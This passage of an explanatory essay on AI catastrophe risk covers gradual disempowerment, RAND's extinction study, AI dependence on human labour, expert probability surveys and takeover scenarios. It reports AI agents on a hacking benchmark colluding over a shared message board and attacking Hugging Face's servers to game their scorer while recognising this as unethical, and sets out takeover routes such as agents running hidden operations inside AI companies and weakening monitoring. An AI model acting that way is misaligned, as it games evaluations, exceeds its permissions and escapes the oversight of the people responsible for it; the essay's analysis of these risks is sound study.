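Wider ownership could help more. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and a country could pay one from a fund that holds shares in AI companies. But even a popular dividend depends on politics. Since 2016, Alaska's politicians have often paid less than the amount set by the original formula.

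*Position* proposes that governments tax AI use early, while they still have a reason to care about citizens. The tax would pay for people's needs, but it would also make governments more dependent on AI companies, which is part of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI revenue too, and they accept that measures to limit AI's influence are mostly stopgaps. They also suggest rules that keep humans in charge of critical decisions, and AI representatives that argue for people's interests. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

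Some older protections still look useful. Laws against pollution work whether or not the polluter means any harm. Keeping humans in the police and the army would keep people in place who can refuse an order. Goldstein's cap on the speed of AI progress would give voters time to react. All of these are much easier to introduce while governments still need their citizens, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind others.

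### Voters, owners and earlier automation

Critics doubt that people would let this happen. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that even if human work became worthless, humans would still own the companies and the machines. These owners would receive the income that used to go to workers, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. The essay also argues that a slow problem is easier to fix than a sudden one, because people can study it as it develops and use AI to help.

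If AI systems did what their owners wanted, the leaders of the United States, China and a few large companies could ask them for honest warnings. Only a small number of people would then have to agree to slow down. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power to obedient AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or a small group of people gaining nearly all the power.

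No data supports that guess, but the argument for it is good. A small group of very rich people would still need clean air and food, which makes extinction less likely. But everyone else would lose their influence either way.

Defenders of the theory reply that people can be formally in charge without having power. Britain collects taxes in the name of King Charles, who has no say in how the government spends them. A company's owners could end up in a similar position if they couldn't understand what its machines were doing.

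A second objection is that institutions have coped with automation before. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, expects most workers displaced by AI to find new jobs, as in the past (ITIF 2026). In *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), ITIF adds that labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to about 21% for the tax base to keep weakening for a decade, a scenario it considers too extreme to plan for.

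Past automation is good evidence about machines that do some jobs, but much weaker evidence about machines that could also do the new jobs that automation creates. ITIF's model is about when tax revenue would fall, while the theory is about who pays the taxes. A government could collect more money than ever and still need its citizens less if a smaller share of that money came from them.

Pensioners fit the theory less well. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet democracies treat them rather well because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the law of AI agents, argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But today's pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and nobody knows how well a government would treat its citizens if almost none of them worked.

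### What the evidence shows so far

Kulveit and colleagues say that workers' share of the American economy stayed close to 60% for over a century. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that on a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming, the share fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports an even lower share.

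The fall in US workers' share of GDP looks like the first step of the theory, but most of it came before modern AI. McGeever, in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, blames weaker bargaining power for workers, new technology and globalisation. The figures show that workers' share can shrink slowly for decades without anyone stopping it, but not that AI is the cause or that governments care less about citizens as a result.

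There is also some evidence about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the chatbot might give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. They found severe cases of each kind in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some, people asked for word-for-word scripts for romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged.

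Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users submitted as feedback, though the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations above average. This fits the idea that people might hand over control willingly, but it is weak evidence about institutions, because someone who lets a chatbot write his love letters can still vote.

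The larger theory is hard to test because its early stages look like success, with cheaper goods, faster growth and better public services, so a supporter can read almost any good news as a warning. Researchers could test it more fairly by following countries as more of their tax revenue comes from AI companies, and checking whether courts, elections and public services get worse. If none of these got worse over decades in several such countries, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

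### Whether a slow loss could end in violence

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating people as onlookers. He says they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that could stop the decline, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. His examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

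Resistance might prevent the slow loss of power, or it might make the loss violent. Jedlička thinks the loss could be gradual for years until a revolt seemed to come out of nowhere. He imagines people whose living depends on AI fighting people who have lost their jobs or freedom. That would be a civil war between humans, and it would become a robot war only if AI systems also fought for goals of their own.

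The Luddites lost after Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent thousands of soldiers against them. A future revolt might face machines instead of soldiers, and a government with less need for the rebels' work afterwards. The history of kings is a little more encouraging for people who want to resist a slow loss of power, though not for people who want the loss to be peaceful. English kings didn't just drift into being figureheads, since Charles I fought Parliament over his powers and was executed in 1649.

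Critch and Russell's worst ending includes a military conflict between humans and the automated companies. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, some people try to take back control by force, and the machines kill them "as pests". Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. The possible causes of death he lists include armed conflict, pollution and the loss of resources, so his estimate isn't limited to extinction without war.

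Powell's work on shifting power helps explain why the fighting might come so late. In the earlier example, peace saved the two sides 25 points, and humans attacked because they expected a sudden loss of 40. Suppose instead that humans lose two points a year for thirty years. The loss in any single year is too small to justify a war, so a sensible government keeps the peace every year and ends up 60 points worse off.

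A slow loss of power can lead to a robot war, but a slower loss makes an early war less likely. If people didn't fight until they were hungry, they would be fighting the machines that ran their farms, power stations and police, and the fight would probably be too short and one-sided to count as a war.

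## Whether machines could exterminate humanity, and whether they would

A side that loses a war usually survives it. Germany and Japan surrendered completely in 1945 after losing millions of people, yet most Germans and Japanese survived. Machines that beat humanity might also leave most people alive, either because they couldn't kill everyone or because they had no reason to.

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) named two broad routes that worry experts: people could turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Either could cause a catastrophe, though most catastrophes do not kill everyone.

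### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether an AI system that was trying to kill every human could succeed. The study didn't address whether one would try. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

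The team looked at nuclear war, disease and deliberate climate change, and judged nuclear war the least likely of the three to kill everyone. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads, and the team concluded that some people would probably survive even if all of them went off. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to poison all the world's farmland.

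Disease was harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. The main obstacle for an attacker is that the disease would have to reach every community, and communities would isolate themselves once they heard the news. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team couldn't tell whether this was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out.

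The team thought people could survive a faster version of ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible disproof of its hypothesis. However, producing enough gas would require running a huge chemical industry without inspectors noticing, and the team found it unclear what AI would contribute.

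The report says an AI system would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or trick people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The team concluded that an AI system without all four would fail. They also thought somebody could plausibly build one that had all four, perhaps without meaning to.

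RAND's finding that extinction would have to be deliberate, the first item on the list, applies only to the routes it examined, which involve weapons and sabotage. It doesn't cover the side effects of an economy that no longer depends on people. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, machines cover farmland with solar panels and people starve, even though the machines don't have extinction as a goal.

### Control first, killing later

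The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, objected that RAND had imagined the attack in the wrong order. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, points out that conquerors rarely kill everybody in the territory they want. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system that gained control by killing a small share of humanity could kill the rest later, by any method and over any length of time.

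The Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it was. The bombing followed four days of fighting against a large invading army, which then occupied the country. An AI side would also need an occupying force of robots or of people willing to serve it. The Observatory suggests that the AI side could hire people or win them over through social media.

A commenter replied that RAND had deliberately asked only about methods of killing, and that loss of control was a different subject. That's fair to RAND, but the Observatory is right that such a narrow question can mislead. Someone who reads that it is very hard for AI to kill everyone may conclude that humans are fairly safe, when keeping control could be the harder and more important step.

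### Why killing everyone early would be self-defeating

AI systems run on chips that break down, in buildings that need electricity and cooling. People mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and repair the cables. If everyone died tomorrow, most power stations would stop within days or weeks, and the AI systems would stop with them. The RAND report makes the same point about a pandemic, according to The Sociable. An AI system would have to kill isolated survivors while the infrastructure it ran on was shutting down.

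Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls the alternative "self-sufficient AI". Such systems would have enough mines, factories and robots to keep growing their own population if a plague killed every human. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, published as *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she guesses, and Lee agrees, that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

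This dependence protects humanity as a whole much better than it protects any particular person. Fifty million people are about 0.6% of the world's population. The AI side would need more than that, because those people would need farmers, doctors and eventually children to replace them, but if it understood its own supply chain it could still manage without most of us.

It also doesn't prevent a takeover. Machines that had won could pay or threaten the necessary people to keep working. Lee describes a society in which an AI system makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces so that it can tell them exactly what to do. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

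Cotra therefore wants researchers to track how many people the AI industry needs each year. If it needed only a thousand, that many frightened or willing helpers could keep the machines running, and killing everyone else would no longer shut them down. Nobody has yet mapped how much of the work in chip plants, mines and power stations still needs a human.

### When the dependence might end

In the January post *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) suggests that machines could plausibly manage without people within five to ten years. In the debate, she puts the chance of this happening within ten years at more than half. Lee puts it at less than 10% within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

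Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about the physical world. Cotra thinks poor brains hold robots back more than poor bodies do, so better AI could make existing robots much more useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory, where somebody has to repair it.

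Lee's favourite cautionary example is the small wheeled delivery robot made by a company called Starship. Six years before the debate, he watched these robots deliver lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why.

Chipmaking also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because it is profitable, and that cleverer systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

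Lee's most convincing point is about the tasks left over after most work is automated. Robots may do 99% of the work in a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the other 1%. The same is true of work on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world. Even nearly complete automation could therefore leave machines dependent on many people in many places.

Cotra also thinks very advanced AI might do without ordinary robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Such machines would remove most of the protection described here, and counting factory robots would give people no warning of them.

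### Robots, drones and factories in 2026

Companies now make humanoid robots in large numbers, though counts vary widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one count of 19,100 worldwide, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese trade group's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports a figure of more than 40,000 from the head of another industry body. The sources differ less on where the robots come from. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts the Chinese share above 97%.

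The research firm Counterpoint, which produced the count of 22,000, later counted more than 38,000 for the first nine months, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Most of the growth came from jobs such as greeting visitors in shops and amusement parks. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) has a photograph of an AgiBot robot performing a tea ceremony. Factories and warehouses also took robots, but mainly for experiments. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 robots in total by September.

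These numbers could grow quickly. Suppose companies ship 54,000 humanoids in 2026, which assumes that fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, and then double their output every year. By the end of 2034 they would have made about 28 million, comparable to Cotra's tens of millions of people. But if each robot lasted only a year, about 14 million would still be working. A robot that can pour tea also can't necessarily repair a transformer, so the count matters less than what the robots can do and how long they last.

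Drones are much more useful in a war than humanoids are. Russia and Ukraine have used enormous numbers of them, and some can follow a target for the last part of the flight without a pilot. But people still build them, charge them and carry them to the front. Factories also depend on people. In Japan, Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since 2001, with hardly anyone inside for weeks at a time, but people supply the parts and fix whatever breaks.

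In another post, Ajeya Cotra describes a much later stage, in which every country relies on an entirely automated military and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. No country is near that point, so AI systems that started a war in 2026 would have very few soldiers, even with plenty of software.

### Seven hundred agents and an exam

The summer 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, is the best evidence so far on whether AI systems would act together. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had its own task and shouldn't have been able to contact the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did instead.

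Perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On July 8, one of them started a message board in a software store that all the agents could reach, and more than 50 joined within hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

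The agents attacked Hugging Face's servers to look for clues about how to fool the scorer, the program that marked the test. They didn't need to steal the answers, because they had already found a way to work them out, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them.

The agents sometimes cooperated impressively. They formed teams, shared tools and agreed on rules about who could change what. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. After a case of mistaken identity, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. Several risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, sometimes because other agents pressured them. At other times they cooperated very badly. One agent proposed a risky step, gave everyone about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

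The attack bears on the claim that machines would act as one side. More than 90% of the agents active on the board when it took off joined in, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as out of bounds and unethical. They had no bodies, no shared grievance and no advance plan. A general inclination to help their "peers" and a common interest in beating the same test were enough for them to join.

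But cooperation was easy in this case, because about 95% of the agents were copies of a single model and they all had the same problem. Systems from rival companies, with different goals, might not trust each other so readily. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to work together in some situations, which may explain part of the behaviour. The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack, to do most of the reading.

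The agents were trying to pass a test, and the incident gives very little reason to think they wanted to fight humanity. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigation did not examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

It gives even less reason to think they could have won, because they depended completely on somebody else's computers. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because some outside process had ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

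Cotra drew a more alarming lesson in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months, AI agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, which could bring in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. If companies, governments and armies then handed more and more work to these agents, the agents might eventually be able to seize power by force.

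One reader listed ways a takeover could happen, such as a sudden robot coup, and thought most wouldn't be available in six months. Another replied that Cotra expected only the first step by then. Cotra's concern about that step is reasonable, because the agents kept a large secret project going for days while paying little attention to hiding it from people. But her "50%" describes how the agents' behaviour felt to her. The later steps depend on people handing over factories and weapons, and the incident gives no evidence of how soon they will do that.

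### Reasons to kill

Suppose AI systems take over and can run everything without human help. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives three main reasons why people might then die.

The first reason machines might exterminate humanity is that killing people could help them win, or stay in power afterwards. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" People who had built one powerful AI system could build another, which might be a much more serious rival than any human army.

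The second reason is industrial expansion. Machines expanding as fast as they could might boil the oceans with waste heat, or take apart the living world for energy and materials. Humanity would die out as a side effect, as in the famine described in the previous section, but far faster.

Third, an AI system might actively want to harm people because its training involved humans so heavily that it developed some strange goal about them. This is the closest of the three possibilities to the films. Greenblatt thinks it is unlikely but not negligible.

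The balance between these reasons depends on how strong the machines are. A weaker AI side would have more reason to kill large numbers of people, since it couldn't be sure of winning otherwise. But it would be less able to kill everyone, and it would probably still need human workers. A far stronger side could win with few deaths and then kill everyone by accident through its construction projects. An evenly matched robot war, the kind Goldstein describes, might therefore be very bloody but less likely to end in extinction than a quick, quiet takeover by something much more powerful.

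### Reasons to spare

Greenblatt's main reason for hope is that machines would have to give up very little to keep people alive. He thinks doing so would probably delay the machines' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. They would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space, so an AI system that cared about people even slightly might keep them alive.

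An AI might have several reasons to keep humans alive. Training could leave it with a little concern for them, even if the training failed in more important ways. The AI might also expect to meet aliens, some of whom would reward it for having spared humans. Or it might suspect that it lives in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation is watching how it treats the weak. The strangest reason is that sparing humans could be its side of a deal with beings it will never meet, in which each side does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same.

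These last ideas sound like science fiction and may be wrong, but an AI system wouldn't have to think them likely to act on them. If sparing people takes a billionth of its resources, a small chance of a reward or a punishment could be enough reason to do it.

Greenblatt also describes how a small amount of concern could fail:

- The AI system might be impatient, so that losing a month mattered a great deal to it. Impatient systems would also have less to gain from a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans.
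- Several AI systems might be racing each other, and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind.
- The system might simply never get round to it. Human organisations are very bad at looking after tiny, cheap priorities that have nothing to do with their main work.

An AI system that cared only a little about humans would not save much besides people. It could boil the oceans and still keep humans alive in a shelter, because saving the planet takes more resources than saving its inhabitants.

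### Would takeover mean extinction?

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, there would be about a 25% chance of everyone dying as a result within 300 years. Including disasters that leave survivors, he expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive at the time. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort", but they show where the numbers come from.

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance that everyone dies | Other deaths |
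|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to harm people | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if industry doesn't kill everyone |

Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain. In a 2024 essay about sunlight, Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence could spare the Earth by giving up only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. But he argues that the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune was about $77, and Arnault won't give you $77 just because he'd hardly notice. Likewise, a superintelligence that doesn't care about sparing the Earth may not give up even that little sunlight.

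Soares also argues that machines would use drones for any useful work rather than trade with people, because drones don't have to be paid. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, a critic put the chance of a takeover killing billions of people closer to 50% than to 99%.

Both sides agree that people would die if the machines had all the power and no reason to keep them alive. They disagree about whether the machines would have a reason. Greenblatt puts the chance that they would have at least a small reason at about 85%, and the chance that it would then be enough to save most people at about 80%. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance that most people are spared, which leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that industry would kill most people. Some further adjustments lower his figure to a quarter.

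A commenter on the notes used the same reasoning but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. Using 12% instead of 85% lowers the product to about 10%, which leaves about a 90% chance that industry kills most people. Nearly all of the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates comes from this one probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

The commenter argues for a low number on the grounds that caring about real people is a very specific goal. If developers were skilled enough to give an AI system that goal, it probably wouldn't have taken over in the first place. If they got the goal only partly right, the system might fill the world with crude simulations of humans praising its work.

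That may be too strict. Developers could fail to make a system obedient but still give it a dislike of killing, just as a badly brought-up child may steal but be unwilling to murder. Today's chatbots, which learn from human writing, express plenty of concern for people, though this is weak evidence of how a far more powerful system would act. The Arnault comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, because very rich people do give large sums to causes they care about, including the protection of rare animals that can do nothing for them. It seems overconfident to predict near-certain extinction, or to claim with confidence that half of humanity would survive.

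Greenblatt doesn't think the disagreement should change much about what people do now, since those who survived a takeover would still have lost control of the future for good. He is right that both outcomes are worth a great deal of effort to prevent. But the difference between a one in four chance of extinction and a nine in ten chance would matter a lot to anyone alive at the time.

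## What expert probabilities of extinction measure

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports much higher estimates. In its list, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50% with no deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, by contrast, thinks the chance is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

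These people disagree, but they also answered different questions. Surveys of experts have the same problem, and almost none includes a question about a robot war.

### Why one survey gives 5%, 10% and 19%

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It questioned 2,778 of them in October 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the results in a journal.

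The survey had three versions of its extinction question, and nobody saw more than one. Each version asked for the probability that something would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives the wording and the results:

| What might cause it | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
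| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A journalist can accurately report 5%, 10% or 19% from this survey. The 5% is the median answer to the question about AI advances in general, and the 10% and 19% are the median and mean answers to the question about losing control.

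The means are much higher than the medians because a few very high answers pull up a mean but not a median. For example, five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same as the researchers in the top row. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of real answers to that question run from 0% to 70%, so neither the mean nor the median describes a view that most researchers share.

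The researchers' median estimate was also higher for losing control of AI than for AI advances in general. This can't be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a disaster. This looks like the mistake the Istanbul forecasters made about Poland, judging a more detailed story to be more likely. Different people answered each version, but AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2022.

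AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The median doubled because of a small shift in answers. Across the three versions of the question, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

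### What trained forecasters say

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It included 88 superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting things like elections and wars, usually a few months or years ahead. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with no mention of disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report the results:

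| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.5% to 10% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters', so it matters which one people quote. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions only a chance "near 3 per cent" when it describes the tournament.

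In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a smaller disaster than extinction, in which AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

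A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's population, more than 800 million people, would be one of the worst events in history, but it would not be close to extinction.

Several estimates of about 10% have now appeared, and it is easy to think that they support each other. They are about very different events:

| Who | What might happen | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | 10% (median) |
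| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Forecasting Institute's experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% (median) |
| 272 experts surveyed by researchers at MIT, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | More than 10% for each of 18 types of risk |

A very expensive computer failure could count in the last row without hurting anyone.

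### Almost nobody asks about war

A researcher who answers 10% to the AI Impacts question might be picturing killer robots, terrorists who use AI to design a disease, or a comfortable world in which machines make all the decisions and humans can never take back control. The question covers all of these outcomes, so the answer can't be the probability of a robot war.

In a 2022 survey, 36% of researchers in computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The question used war only to indicate how bad the catastrophe would be, so the answers don't show what kind of catastrophe the researchers had in mind.

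AI Impacts also asked how much concern various problems deserve over the next thirty years. In the December 2024 survey, 83% of researchers thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. For two statements about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, the figures were 46% and 43%, according to Portfolio. People can worry about an outcome because it is likely or because it would be terrible, so these percentages don't show how likely researchers think such a catastrophe is.

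A robot war that humans won would not count in the extinction surveys, because humans would survive and stay in charge. The chance of a robot war could therefore be higher than the chance of extinction, though it could also be much lower.

### Splitting the number into steps

Nobody has measured the probability of extinction through violence, so the best one can do is multiply three probabilities: the chance that humans lose control to AI systems, the chance that this happens violently, and the chance that everyone dies if it does. As in the earlier Skynet example, each probability has to be estimated as if the previous steps had happened.

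Here are two people who agree about the first step. Their numbers are invented:

| Step | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Humans permanently lose control | 20% | 20% |
| The loss is violent | 50% | 25% |
| Everyone dies as a result | 50% | 10% |
| **All three happen** | **5%** | **0.5%** |

Anna's final figure is ten times Ben's, though neither has said anything extreme. Yet both could answer 20% to the main AI Impacts survey question and appear to agree, because a permanent loss of control would count as disempowerment whether or not anyone died.

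These figures also don't cover every way humanity could go extinct. Ben might think a peaceful loss of control has a 20% chance of ending in extinction, perhaps because machines take over the farmland. Since he thinks 75% of losses of control would be peaceful, this adds 3 percentage points to his 0.5%. His total of 3.5% isn't far below Anna's 5%, but most of it comes from disasters without a war.

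Even Anna's 5% is too high for a robot war, because it includes sudden attacks that nobody has time to fight back against.

The arguments about robot wars bear on different steps:

| Step | Reasons for a higher number | Reasons for a lower number |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control | Resources and staying switched on help with many goals; competition pushes people to hand over decisions | AI systems may have scruples; people may notice a slow loss and stop it |
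| The loss is violent | Sudden shifts in power, deals that nobody can enforce, an advantage in attacking first | Bargaining, shared laws, trade; machines may gain control without fighting |
| Everyone dies | Machines may fear rivals that humans could build; their industry may make Earth unlivable | Machines may need human workers; sparing people may cost them very little |

People often use an argument about one step to draw a conclusion about another. For example, they may take RAND's doubts about extinction as a sign that a takeover is unlikely.

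*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilization doesn't imply extinction. The last step, from collapse to extinction, is easy to skip because a war that killed billions would already feel like the end of the world. The dispute over whether AI systems would spare people after a takeover is mainly about this step.

Splitting the probability into parts makes it easier to see what two people disagree about, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate, since each part is still a guess.

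### How far to trust the figures

When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, because extinction hasn't happened to us before and nobody would be left to check if it did.

Small changes in wording can also have huge effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. People gave much lower numbers if they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are used to working with numbers, which may help, but their answers also differ oddly between similar questions. In December 2024 they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better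 and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain by the definitions alone.

People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* raised this problem with earlier surveys, because researchers who thought the whole subject was stupid might not have replied. In December 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got a 10% response rate. About 760 people gave a risk of 10% or more, which is half of those who answered the question. If everyone who didn't answer thought the risk was lower, the share among all those invited would be only about 4%.

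That is an extreme assumption, and a low response rate is normal for a survey this size. The bias could also go the other way, because the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows more clearly the danger of surveying a self-selected group. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers. Before the event, their median answer was already in the 40% to 60% range.

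Experts who know more about the arguments tend to be more worried, but it isn't clear why. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, so some low estimates may come from people who haven't looked into the risk. But people who were already frightened also have more reason to spend years reading about it.

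It is also hard to know how much weight to give AI researchers' forecasts relative to superforecasters'. The researchers understand the technology, but building AI doesn't train anyone to predict wars or the behaviour of governments. Superforecasters have been tested on events like those, but only over months or years, and this question covers eight decades. Averaging the two groups' answers doesn't fill these gaps.

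Agreement between many sources can also be misleading. Kauk put the main AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%, with much less spread than among the researchers. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models were probably trained on the same polls everyone else has read, so their answers add almost no new evidence. People may also say 10% partly because it has become a respectable answer.

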